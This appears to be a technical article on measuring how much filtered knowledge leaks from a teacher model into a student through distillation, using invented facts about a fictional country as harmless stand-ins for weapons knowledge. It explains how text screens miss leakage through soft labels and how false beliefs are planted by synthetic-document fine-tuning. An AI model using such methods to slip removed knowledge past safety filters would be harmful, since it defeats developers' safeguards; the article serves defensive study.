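# Measuring how much knowledge leaks through distillation, using invented facts and harmless stand-in domains

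## Distillation, screening and the reason for using harmless knowledge

Knowledge distillation is a method for training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers first used it to compress large models into smaller ones that take less compute to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. On a task of recognising handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's outputs, it made 74. Only the large network's training had included images shifted by a pixel or two, yet the smaller one gained much of the benefit. A student can therefore learn things from its teacher that its own training examples do not contain, which is a problem when somebody has deliberately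 removed those things.

Developers can deliberately filter documents on dangerous subjects out of the data used for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to score every document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, deleted those that scored above a threshold, and trained models from scratch on the rest. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that first checks documents against a list of terms, then reviews more closely only those containing more than two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents needed no further check. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most frontier laboratories use some basic filtering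 of this kind.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among recent models that went through some form of teacher-student distillation after pretraining, and notes that builders of open models commonly train on text from closed commercial ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, then merged two teachers into the final model by distillation. Beam's safety teacher started from the same filtered model, so the report gives no sign of a leak. A developer using an outside teacher whose training data had not been filtered this way would have no such assurance. The filtered student might recover some of the removed knowledge from the teacher's outputs, and the practical question is how much.

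### Logits, softmax and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers call these scores logits. The softmax function turns the logits zᵢ into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher value flattens the distribution and a lower value sharpens it.

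Suppose an experimenter has trained a teacher on the invented fact that the quince is the staple food of Bresk, a fictional country. The text so far is "The market stall from Bresk sold", and for simplicity the vocabulary has only four words. The numbers below are made up for illustration. The student in the last column was trained on filtered data that doesn't contain the fact. Its logits equal the teacher's except for "quinces", where its logit is −1.

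| Next word | Teacher's logit | Teacher, T = 0.5 | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student before distillation, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bread | 5 | 86.5% | 64.4% | 45.5% | 66.4% |
| apples | 4 | 11.7% | 23.7% | 27.6% | 24.4% |
| cheese | 3 | 1.6% | 8.7% | 16.7% | 9.0% |
| quinces | 2 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 10.2% | 0.2% |

The planted fact appears as a modest increase in the probability of an unlikely word. Raising the temperature, T, makes that increase larger, which is why Hinton and colleagues introduced temperature into distillation. In their digit task the teacher was nearly always confident and correct, so much of what it had learned lay in the ratios between tiny probabilities. It might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. Probabilities that small barely affect the training loss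 at T = 1, so Hinton and colleagues raised T for both teacher and student during training and set it back to 1 afterwards. They also showed that at very high temperatures, once the logits are centred on zero, distillation amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two models' logits, so an unlikely word counts as much as a likely one.

Sharpening has the opposite effect. *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (Cha and Cho, 2025) shows this with a toy distribution of eight separate clusters. A very simple student was trained on samples from a teacher that had been sharpened until nearly all its samples came from one region. The student's samples became far more plausible, with their average log-probability under the true distribution rising from −20.26 to −0.70. But the student covered much less of the true data, whose average log-probability under the student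 fell from −2.64 to −42.45. A student language model probably loses rare knowledge in the same way when a developer samples from its teacher at low temperature. If so, a measurement of leakage holds only for the sampling temperature used.

### The two training losses

In sequence distillation the teacher generates text and the student trains on it as on any other text. The loss is the usual cross-entropy. With x for the prompt, y₁, y₂, … for the teacher's tokens and Q for the student's probabilities, it is

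L(text) = −Σₙ log Q(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The loss is low when the student gives high probability to each token the teacher produced. Some versions sample these tokens at random from the teacher. In the original version for language, which Lambert traces to Kim and Rush in 2016, the teacher supplies a single high-probability output, so unlikely words almost never appear.

In soft-label distillation the student trains to match the teacher's whole distribution P at every position. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

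L(soft) = Σₙ Σᵥ P(v | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) · log [ P(v | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) / Q(v | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) ]

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Many papers write this loss as a cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities. This doesn't change how the student is trained, because that cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on the teacher.

In the market stall example, the teacher under sequence distillation most likely produces "bread", and the student's training text reads "The market stall from Bresk sold bread." The loss at that position is −log 0.664, or about 0.41. Training raises the student's logit for "bread" and lowers the other three logits, including the one for "quinces". A teacher never trained on the fact could have produced the same sentence and the same update.

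Under soft-label distillation, the student trains on all four probabilities. The KL divergence is about 0.065, and it comes entirely from the mismatch over "quinces", because it would be zero if the student's logit for that word were 2. At T = 1, the gradient for each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, so this example pushes "quinces" up by about 0.03 and the other words slightly down. This moves the student towards the planted fact even though the training sentence doesn't mention quinces.

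The direction of the KL divergence also affects how fast improbable knowledge transfers, so two experiments that both report "distillation on the teacher's probabilities" can differ a good deal in that speed. The formula above is the forward version, which penalises the student for giving too little probability to any token that is plausible under the teacher's distribution. Much recent work swaps P and Q. This reverse version penalises the student mainly for giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher's distribution. In the example, the reverse divergence is about 0.026, and the upward push on "quinces" is roughly a sixth as strong as in the forward version, because the correction is scaled by the student's own low probability for the word.

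The difference between sampled text and soft labels would shrink with enough text. A teacher sampling at T = 1 produces "quinces" about three times in a hundred, and averaged over many samples, the cross-entropy loss pulls the student towards the same distribution as the forward KL, though more slowly and with more noise. This assumes that the student trains on all the samples, but a cautious developer would withhold some of them.

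### Why a screen works on text and not on a table

Text screening means removing the teacher-written samples that state or hint at the target knowledge before the student trains on them. The simplest screen is a list of forbidden words. A list can miss hints such as "the sour yellow fruit they eat in Bresk", so researchers often add a classifier or a second language model as a judge. In the market-stall example, a word list is enough to delete the three sentences in a hundred that mention quinces. The remaining sentences mention bread, apples and cheese in the proportions that the filtered student already had, so they carry no trace of the fact.

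That result depends on the numbers chosen for the table, where the planted fact changed one logit and left the rest alone. Real training shifts many tokens at once. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small teachers to favour a particular animal and compared the teachers' ten likeliest next tokens with those of the untouched model. Words related to the animal appeared more than a hundred times as often in the teachers' lists as in the untouched model's, but most of the changes involved tokens unrelated to animals. Experiments are needed to determine whether such side effects carry anything to a student through screened text.

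Tang and colleagues screened their text thoroughly. Their soft-label experiments used on-policy distillation, in which the student wrote continuations of ordinary documents and the teacher supplied only probabilities. They first used a list of 238 words to remove 13.5% of the source documents. At every training step they then checked the student's new continuations, removing about a quarter when the teacher had the animal preference and about one in twenty-five when it did not. Afterwards, a larger language model checked the surviving continuations for even subtle references and flagged 0.29% of them, against 0.09% in the comparison runs. This is close to clean by the standards of text screening, but the loss at every position still included the teacher's probability for the animal's name.

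A screen works by accepting or rejecting samples, so it has nothing to delete when the teacher provides a probability table instead. The table has an entry for every token at every position, including the forbidden tokens. The models that Tang and colleagues used most have 50,304 entries per position, so a continuation of 128 tokens comes with about 6.4 million probabilities. No reader or classifier can check those for meaning as they would a sentence.

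The nearest substitute is to mask individual tokens. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) kept only the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, masked any that their text filter would have rejected, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Tang and colleagues removed 43 spellings of animal names from the loss, which sharply reduced the transfer but did not always eliminate it. Masking suits a target that can be identified by a short list of words, but most knowledge has no such list. "Quince" is an ordinary word that the teacher learned to connect with Bresk. A developer who wanted to mask a technical subject would have to remove many common words, and would still leave the connections among the words that remained.

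### Leakage as a difference

To say how much knowledge got through, one needs a comparison. Here leakage means the student's score on the target knowledge above that of a matched student whose teacher never had it:

leakage = score(student of the teacher with the knowledge) − score(student of the teacher without it)

The two students start from the same model and train in the same way on the same prompts. Leakage is the difference between their scores, not the change in one student's score since before distillation, because any extra training can change a score, for instance by making the student better at the answer format. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, had it answer unrelated questions, removed anything about counting or spelling, and trained a student on the remaining answers. The student's counting accuracy rose from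 27.3% to 44.1%. A matched student, trained on answers from a teacher without the special training, scored 26.6%, so leakage was 17.5 percentage points.

### The trouble with real hazardous knowledge

The most direct experiment would distil a teacher with weapons-relevant knowledge into a filtered student, then test the student. But the test material is itself dangerous, and somebody has to write or collect the documents and correct answers, store them, and share them with anyone who wants to repeat the work. Chen and colleagues faced this problem even before training a model. They had no labelled documents to check their classifier against, so they took a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that lacked the usual refusals, prompted it with questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of weapons-relevant knowledge, and used its answers as their harmful examples.

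The student may also know part of the subject already. Filters miss things, and much of the underlying science is in harmless documents. The filtered model that Chen and colleagues tested still scored 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites earlier findings that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise benign documents, and that language models sometimes gained knowledge seemingly absent from their training data. A matched control removes a constant head start from the comparison. It helps less if distillation merely makes half-learned material easier to recall, because the score then rises even though the student learned little new.

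Nobody has a complete list of what a large teacher model learned from web text, and a test with a few hundred questions covers only a small part of it. If the student fails a question, the screen may have worked, or the teacher may never have learned the answer. When experimenters plant the knowledge themselves, they have the complete list, so they can check every item in the teacher and report what fraction reached the student.

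Researchers can use three kinds of harmless material. Invented facts, such as the diet of Bresk, describe people, places or events that do not exist. Random associations are arbitrary pairings or rules that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small, randomly initialised neural network. A stand-in domain is a harmless real subject, such as medicine or Korean text, that researchers treat as if it were hazardous and keep out of the student's data.

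No published study appears to have planted a fictional world in a language-model teacher and then compared distillation on sampled text with distillation on soft labels. The evidence comes from studies that each use part of this design, and they differ in what they put into the teacher and how.

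## Planting invented facts in a teacher

To plant knowledge in a teacher, an experimenter invents a set of facts, checks that no existing model can answer questions about them, turns them into documents, trains the teacher on the documents and confirms that it has learned them. A mistake at any step distorts the measured leakage. If a fact is easy to guess, for example, students will score well on it whether or not their teachers learned it.

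### What to write

The simplest facts to plant are random pairings of people and attributes. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) describes 10,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, job and employer drawn independently at random. A person's employer therefore gives no clue to their birth city, and a guess from the list of 200 cities has a 1 in 200 chance of being right. Random draws also let the experimenter count knowledge in bits. An answer with N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, which is about 7.6 bits for a birth city and 47 for all five attributes. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) measures a model's knowledge as the number of bits it reliably stores. An experimenter could measure both teacher and student this way and report what share of the teacher's bits reached the student.

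If a student's score on random pairs rises, the teacher is almost the only possible explanation. But unlike most knowledge, the pairs are unrelated to anything else. A teacher's text about another subject is unlikely to hint at one, and a student can't infer a missing pair from the pairs it has.

Facts about fictitious people and events are closer to ordinary knowledge. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early set of such facts to test machine unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model after training. The set has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. No web page mentioned these authors, so the researchers knew exactly which training examples had taught a model about them. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning methods. In a leakage experiment, such facts could show what knowledge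 passes from teacher to student through ordinary prose, since a teacher can write about an author's childhood without naming the birthplace. But the facts are mostly separate from one another, so they can't show whether a student would piece a subject together from fragments.

That requires a connected world, in which some facts follow from others. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) generates fictional people with family and friendship ties, along with questions that follow chains of up to seven links, such as who is the sister of a parent of someone's friend. A program writes both the articles about these people and the questions, so every answer can be checked. These worlds are used to train search agents, which look up the articles and don't need to memorise them, but an experimenter could train a teacher on the same articles.

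### A small invented world

The experimenter can extend Bresk, the fictional country from the market-stall example, into a world of connected facts. The table below lists atomic facts (those that don't follow from anything else), a rule, and the consequences of applying the rule to those facts. The experimenter puts the atomic facts and the rule in the teacher's documents but leaves out the consequences.

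| Kind | Statement | In the documents? | Test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact | Frost destroyed Tovin's quince harvest in 1911 | Yes | In which year did Tovin lose its quince harvest? |
| Atomic fact | Hail destroyed Sarrow's quince harvest in 1914 | Yes | In which year did Sarrow lose its quince harvest? |
| Rule | A town that loses its quince harvest repaints its bell tower the next year | Yes | What does a town in Bresk do the year after it loses its quince harvest? |
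| Consequence | Tovin repainted its bell tower in 1912 | No | In which year did Tovin repaint its bell tower? |
| Consequence | Sarrow repainted its bell tower in 1915 | No | In which year did Sarrow repaint its bell tower? |

The rule is deliberately odd. If towns that lost their harvest paid less tax, a model could guess the rule from general knowledge, so a correct answer would be weak evidence of leakage.

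If, after distillation, a student can give 1911 and the rule but not 1912, individual facts have reached it but it can't combine them. If it gives 1912 but neither 1911 nor the rule, the teacher has probably inferred the consequence, which has leaked without its premises. This could easily happen with screened text. A word filter that deletes every sentence containing "quince", "harvest", "frost" or "hail" would keep the sentence "The painters finished Tovin's bell tower in the summer of 1912." A student that already had the rule could even infer the lost harvest from that sentence.

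Of these kinds of planted knowledge, a connected world is the most like what developers actually filter, because technical subjects also consist of facts and rules with consequences. It is also the hardest to score, because a student may know both premises and still reason badly. The experimenter therefore has to ask the teacher the consequence questions first. If the teacher can't produce 1912, the experimenter can't learn anything about leakage from a student that also fails to produce it.

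### Keeping the answers hard to guess

Language models can invent facts in bulk, but their inventions are repetitive. For a trial version of TOFU, Maini and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to invent 50 authors without specifying any details. Most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980, many of them in 1975, and their book titles often used words such as "echoes", "tides" and "whispers". A model that had never seen the data could have done well on questions about birth years by guessing 1975. To fix this, Maini and colleagues chose each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations themselves and gave them to GPT-4, along with keywords from the titles of real books.

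Invented numbers should also be hard to guess. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes 400 fictitious people whose salaries are deliberately not round, because a model could match many round salaries just by predicting that the last three digits are zeros.

A model's score on invented facts may rise before it has learned any of them, even when nobody can guess the answers. *Facts in Stats* (2025) tracked a model's predictions throughout training and found that the model first narrowed its choice to the words that served as answers, and only later learned which answer belonged to which question. Suppose the facts are the birthplaces of invented people, and 200 of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are names of invented cities. A model that has learned only that the answer is one of those cities gives the right one a probability of 1 in 200, up from perhaps 1 in 50,000.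 This 250-fold increase would appear as a large gain in a score based on the probability of the right answer, while accuracy would still be 0.5%.

Real names inside invented facts could also let a model guess some of those facts from what it already knows. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* mixes real universities with invented cities and companies. A model may associate a real university with its home state, but this doesn't help it on average because the researchers drew the attributes independently. Such associations could help a lot with fiction from a language model, which tends to give characters plausible combinations of attributes. Wholly invented names avoid this problem, but they are easy to filter, since a word list that contains "Bresk" catches every sentence naming the country. An experiment that uses them may therefore underestimate how much gets through when the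 subject is expressed in ordinary words.

### FictionalQA

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) tried to make invented facts look like ordinary web text. They used GPT-4o to write 100 short premises for events that never happened. For each premise, they gave the model a year and some random words for inspiration, and told it to avoid science-fiction themes such as time travel. GPT-4o then expanded each premise into a "fictsheet", a structured outline of the people, places, times and causes involved. From each fictsheet it wrote 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. It then wrote five questions for each document, or 7,500 altogether.

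Kirchenbauer and colleagues checked which questions were guessable by having GPT-4o answer each one twice, once with only the question ("blind") and once with the source document in its prompt ("informed"). They dropped exact duplicates and every question that GPT-4o got right blind, which left 3,036 questions. They also made a multiple-choice version, in which the incorrect options were answers to other questions, chosen by a smaller model.

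They then trained Llama and Gemma models of up to about 8 billion parameters on the documents but not on the questions. Fiction made up 5% of the training samples, and the rest was ordinary web text. They had also tried 50% and 100% fiction, but at those rates the models seemed only to memorise the text, with no visible period of generalisation.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues distinguish verbatim memorization, where a model reproduces the exact words of a training document, from factual memorization, where it can answer questions about facts it has only seen in documents. To test for verbatim memorization, they gave a model the start of a document and checked whether it produced the last 50 tokens exactly. The models could do this for training documents that were repeated enough times, but almost never for documents they hadn't trained on.

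Factual memorisation depended on different conditions from verbatim memorisation. Models trained only on the fictsheets, which list the facts in their plainest form, memorised the sheets almost at once but improved least on the questions. Models trained on the varied documents improved more, and larger models improved more than smaller ones. A teacher that can recite its training documents may therefore be unable to answer questions about most of the facts in them.

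Training on invented events can also improve a model's answers about events it never saw, which complicates measuring leakage. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on two-thirds of their events and left out the rest. Accuracy on four-option questions rose from 31.9% to 45.3% for the trained events and from 30.5% to 43.4% for the unseen ones, a difference in gains of only half a percentage point. A control run on web text alone showed no such improvement, so the fiction caused it, apparently by teaching the model what answers in this dataset tend to look like. They conclude that the model learned mostly general patterns, and that the small extra gain on trained events doesn't prove it learned individual facts.

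A teacher could show the 13-point rise while holding hardly any of the planted facts, so the rise does not prove that planting worked. The result also favors a control teacher trained on different invented events from the same pipeline over one trained on no fiction. The teacher with the planted facts might pass on only the style of the answers, and its student could then outscore the student of a no-fiction teacher without learning any of the facts.

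Part of the problem was the multiple-choice format. The option "Western and Eastern" appeared in nearly a third of the questions, often when the question asked for a person, so a model could improve just by learning to reject it. Other questions had two nearly identical options, such as "shared suffering" and "shared suffering and humanity", which may explain why even the largest models levelled off at around 50%. The blind check couldn't catch these faults because GPT-4o answered without seeing the options. Kirchenbauer and colleagues later released a second set, but their published results use the first. For the second set, a newer model wrote the wrong options with the source document in its prompt.

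They acknowledge that realistic fiction is hard to write. It is difficult to make documents both strictly fictional and varied, and they found many duplicate questions despite careful prompting. They suspect that documents about supposedly separate events overlap more than intended. They also asked for simple answers that could be found in the text, which made scoring easier but narrowed the range of questions. Nobody knows whether a model would learn anything from such documents if they made up 0.0005% of a pretraining corpus instead of 5%.

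### How firmly a planted fact takes

Other researchers have tried to plant single facts as deeply as possible. Their main method is synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents as though a false claim were true, and the target model trains on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this method to plant 24 false facts, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F.

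The tests measured whether a model used the fact in related tasks, whether it held to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activations for the fact resembled those for true statements. For example, a model given the cake fact might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on synthetic documents usually passed these tests. Stating the fact in the prompt changed the model's answers, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. Editing the model's weights directly worked poorly on all the tests.

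Plausibility made a large difference. A planted claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law was fragile, and simple classifiers trained on the model's activations could tell it from real knowledge. The classifiers failed on every false claim about events after the model's training data ended, because the model had read nothing that contradicted those claims. It has also read nothing that contradicts facts about an invented country, so these should be among the easier ones to plant.

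Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents while keeping the total at 40,000. Using many different writing prompts hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in indirect reasoning. A teacher trained only on paraphrases might therefore answer direct questions about Bresk correctly but rarely use that knowledge elsewhere, and would probably leak less than one that had absorbed it. The model learned the fact equally well whether the documents mentioned real people and institutions, invented ones or none, so an experimenter can choose names to suit the screen being tested.

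Training can also make a teacher mention a planted fact too often. Slocum and colleagues found that their models tended to bring it up in answer to unrelated questions, so they put a marker at the start of each synthetic document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that using fewer synthetic documents or more unrelated text reduced a similar bias in the models' activations, though both changes also affected how well the models learned the fact. A teacher that mentions quinces when asked about bicycles will put much more of the planted knowledge into the student's training text than one that learned it from a few web pages during pretraining.

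Fine-tuning can also make a teacher worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) report that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, lost much of this ability after fine-tuning on 10,000 documents per fact. Their alternative is to train one model on documents about thousands of facts, each with its fact stated in the prompt, so that the model learns to treat any fact in that position as its own knowledge. On simple questions about facts outside the training set, the share of answers consistent with the fact rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. In principle, one such model could serve as the teacher when the fact is in the prompt and as the clean-teacher control when it is left out. But the model did worst on claims about events after its training data ended,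 which it often attributed to the prompt, and facts about an invented country would probably cause the same problem.

### How many exposures, and when

Experimenters can most easily control how many times a fact appears in a teacher's training data. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, divided invented people into nine equal groups and trained small models on a biography of each person 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times, depending on the group. Each repetition put the sentences in a new order and drew its wording from several templates. When the researchers mixed the biographies into a billion tokens of web text, the models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Most of the rise in recall came between about 10 and 100 exposures. *Physics of Language Models* uses 100 exposures per person as its standard.

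Slocum and colleagues needed far more text. Their planted facts typically began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. Lu and Zhang tested recall by asking for the next word of a biography, whereas Slocum and colleagues were trying to displace existing knowledge in a much larger model and wanted it to reason from the new claim. An experimenter planting random pairs can probably work with the lower range, but a connected world, whose consequences the teacher must infer, may need many more documents.

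A graded design like Lu and Zhang's would suit a leakage experiment well. If the teacher has seen some facts 16 times and others 256 times during training, the experimenter can check whether the facts it saw more often leak more. This comparison is relevant to dangerous knowledge because a teacher may have seen some of it in only a few sources.

Repeating a fact works best when the wording changes. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes biographies with 25 templates for each attribute and reports that shuffling the sentence order was crucial for the model to use its knowledge flexibly. With a fixed order, a model can learn to predict each detail from the sentence before it without connecting it to the person's name.

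The experimenter also has to decide when to plant the facts. Most of these studies fine-tune an existing model, which takes little compute but confines the invented material to a short period at the end of training. Real teachers acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, mixed in with everything else. *Hubble* (2025) describes a more faithful approach that takes more compute. Researchers pretrained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with one version of each on standard data and another on the same kind of data with extra passages inserted. They built these pairs to study memorization, but a pair could also serve as the two teachers in a leakage experiment. They also trained six smaller models with the passages inserted only at particular stages, which would let an experimenter test whether knowledge learned early leaks less than knowledge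 learned late.

### Confirming that the teacher knows

Training loss is a poor guide to whether planting has worked, because two teachers with similar losses can recall quite different numbers of planted facts. Lu and Zhang trained pairs of models on web text mixed with the same biographies. One model in each pair used standard numerical precision, and the other used a 4-bit format that saves computation. Their final losses on held-out text differed by only about 2%, but the 4-bit models needed roughly one and a half times as many exposures to reach the same recall.

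The experimenter therefore has to question the teacher on every planted fact, in wording that doesn't appear in the documents, and ask the same questions of a copy of the model that wasn't trained on those documents. The comparison with the copy matters even more when the planted facts aren't invented, as with the benchmark answers in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), because the model may already have known some of them. If the teacher can answer 800 of 1,000 questions about Bresk and the copy can answer 50 of those 800, 750 facts are usable.

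## Controls and scores that separate leakage from other gains

Suppose the experimenter distils this teacher into a filtered student, then asks the student four-option questions about the 750 usable facts. The student scores 30%, while random guessing would give 25%. Some of the planted knowledge may have leaked, but the student may also have guessed answers from the wording, become better at multiple-choice questions during the extra training, or picked up the general style of the invented facts. The experimenter needs a separate comparison run to rule out each of these other explanations.

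### The comparison runs

The easiest comparison is with the untouched student, which is the filtered student before distillation. Its score shows how many questions the student can answer without the teacher's help. If the untouched and distilled students both score 30%, the questions are probably guessable.

Distillation can change a score for reasons unrelated to the planted knowledge, so the experimenter also needs a clean-teacher control. For *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, researchers trained teachers on exam questions, had them write number sequences, and trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on those sequences. The student's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 26.3% to 29.8%. With a clean teacher it rose to 28.3%, which leaves 1.5 points of leakage. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the clean teacher lowered the score from 50.0%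 to 47.4%, while the exam-trained teacher raised it to 56.3%. Leakage was 8.9 points, more than the 6.3 points the student had gained. The GPQA difference is three questions out of 198 and could easily be luck. The ARC difference is about 100 questions out of 1,172 and is much less likely to be luck in the choice of questions, although most results in the paper come from a single training run.

Soft labels can improve a student even when they contain no knowledge. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) replaced the teacher's probabilities with an equal probability for every class and kept the true labels in the loss. Students trained this way reached 95.7% accuracy on photographed house numbers, against 95.4% with a real teacher and 95.2% with ordinary training. This is a serious problem for experiments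 on a real subject, where a generally better model scores higher. It matters much less for random pairs, because a better model still can't guess them.

A clean teacher with no special training may also be too weak a control. The ARC teacher trained on different questions from those its students answered, so the 8.9-point gain can't come from leaked test answers. It may come from a general skill at exams of that kind, and a control teacher trained on a different exam would show how much of the gain that skill explains.

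For invented facts, the equivalent control is a teacher trained on a different fictional world. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that training on fiction can raise scores on unseen events almost as much as on the trained ones. The experimenter could therefore use the same pipeline to write documents about Velm, a second invented country, and train another teacher on them. The student distilled from each teacher answers questions about both countries and serves as the other's control. For each student, the experimenter subtracts the score on the other country from the score on its own teacher's country. Averaging the two differences cancels out any difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions.

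A stricter control keeps Bresk but shuffles the answers, so that Tovin loses its harvest in 1914 and Sarrow in 1911. Both teachers then know the same names and years, and only the pairings differ. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses a similar test to define missing information, under which a model holds no information about a question if a different answer would not have predictably changed its weights. The shuffled control gives a lower figure than the Velm control because it subtracts vague but real knowledge, such as that Bresk's bad harvests fell in the 1910s.

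The last comparison is a student trained directly on the planted documents, which gives a ceiling. If this student learns almost nothing, it is too small or its training was too short, and a low score after distillation says little about the channel. The ceiling also provides a scale:

share recovered = (distilled student − control) / (directly trained student − control)

When the teacher and student start from the same model, the teacher's score can serve as the ceiling. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Qwen3-1.7B scored 24.2% on GPQA at the start, 56.6% after direct training and 27.3% after distillation on number sequences. Distillation therefore recovered about a tenth of the direct gain. This fraction does not subtract any gain from distilling a clean teacher, because the researchers ran that control only on the smaller model. Leakage can also be expressed as the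 amount of direct training that would give the same score.

### The full design

The experimenter trains twelve students, one for each combination of two teachers, three channels and two kinds of transfer data, to find out what a screen stops and what soft labels add. The transfer data comes from either on-topic prompts, which are about Bresk, or off-topic prompts, which are about something else, such as mending a bicycle. The table follows one planted fact, that frost destroyed Tovin's quince harvest in 1911.

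| Channel | Transfer data | Planted teacher | Clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | On-topic | The text states that Tovin lost its quinces in 1911 | The text contains guesses about Tovin |
| Raw text | Off-topic | Bicycle advice, with an occasional stray mention of quinces | Bicycle advice |
| Screened text | On-topic | No harvests, but perhaps a bell tower that painters finished in 1912 | Guesses about Bresk that pass the same screen |
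| Screened text | Off-topic | Bicycle advice with no mention of Bresk | Bicycle advice |
| Soft labels on the screened text | On-topic | "1911" has a raised probability where a year could follow Tovin's name | The probability is spread over many years |
| Soft labels on the screened text | Off-topic | "Quinces" may have a slightly raised probability | "Quinces" has its usual probability |

The experimenter asks all twelve students when Tovin lost its harvest. The student in the top row of the planted column has trained on the answer. If it usually fails on facts like this one, the students are not learning facts from the text, and low scores in the other rows mean little. A student trained on the screened on-topic text could only work backwards from the bell tower, and would need the rule about repainting to do so. Off-topic screened text contains no such clue, so any leakage there would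 have to come from changes that planting caused in the teacher's other word choices.

One correct answer could be luck, so the experimenter averages over all the facts and subtracts the clean column from the planted column in each row. Suppose leakage is 40 points for raw on-topic text, 6 for screened text and 18 for soft labels on the same screened text. Screening would have reduced leakage by 34 points, and the soft labels would have added 12 back. Those 12 points can be attributed to the soft labels only if the text is the same in both rows. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* controlled for this in its ordinary-language data by using the same 3,000 prompts for both channels.

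Screening can also unbalance the two columns. The screen Tang and colleagues used, for example, rejected far more continuations from the teacher with the animal preference than from the teacher without it. The control student then trains on more text unless the experimenter replaces the rejected samples or randomly discards some of the control's samples. An experimenter who can't train twelve students several times each should drop whole rows and keep both teachers in the remaining rows.

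### What each score misses

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark and can detect partial knowledge, since a student may recognise an answer that it can't produce. But a student can also find the answer by ruling out bad options. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues offered ten options, their weakest model started at around 15% instead of the 10% expected by chance, and larger models started higher. Lucky guesses are also common enough to hide small leaks.

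Guessing almost never works in free recall. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), models memorised arbitrary labels for random number sequences, and a guess would be right about 0.1% of the time. At that rate, 20 correct answers in 1,000 would be strong evidence that a student was not just guessing. However, free recall misses knowledge that a student can recognise but not produce, and strict marking misses correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, even students that had strongly acquired the behaviour scored 0% under exact matching.

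The probability that the student gives to the correct answer can reveal changes too small to show in its answers. In the market-stall example, distillation might raise "quinces" from 0.2% to 1%, and the student would still nearly always answer "bread". Scoring probabilities also removes the noise from sampling answers. In an example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, scoring probabilities instead of one sampled answer per question cuts the variance by two-thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers steadier. In one of his true-or-false examples, doing so tripled the variance that repeated sampling can't remove.

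The probability of the right answer also rises when a student learns only what kind of word to expect. The experimenter can correct for this by comparing the right year's probability with those of other years in Bresk's history. If the probabilities of "1911" and "1914" rise equally after "Tovin lost its harvest in", the student has learned the period but not the year of the lost harvest.

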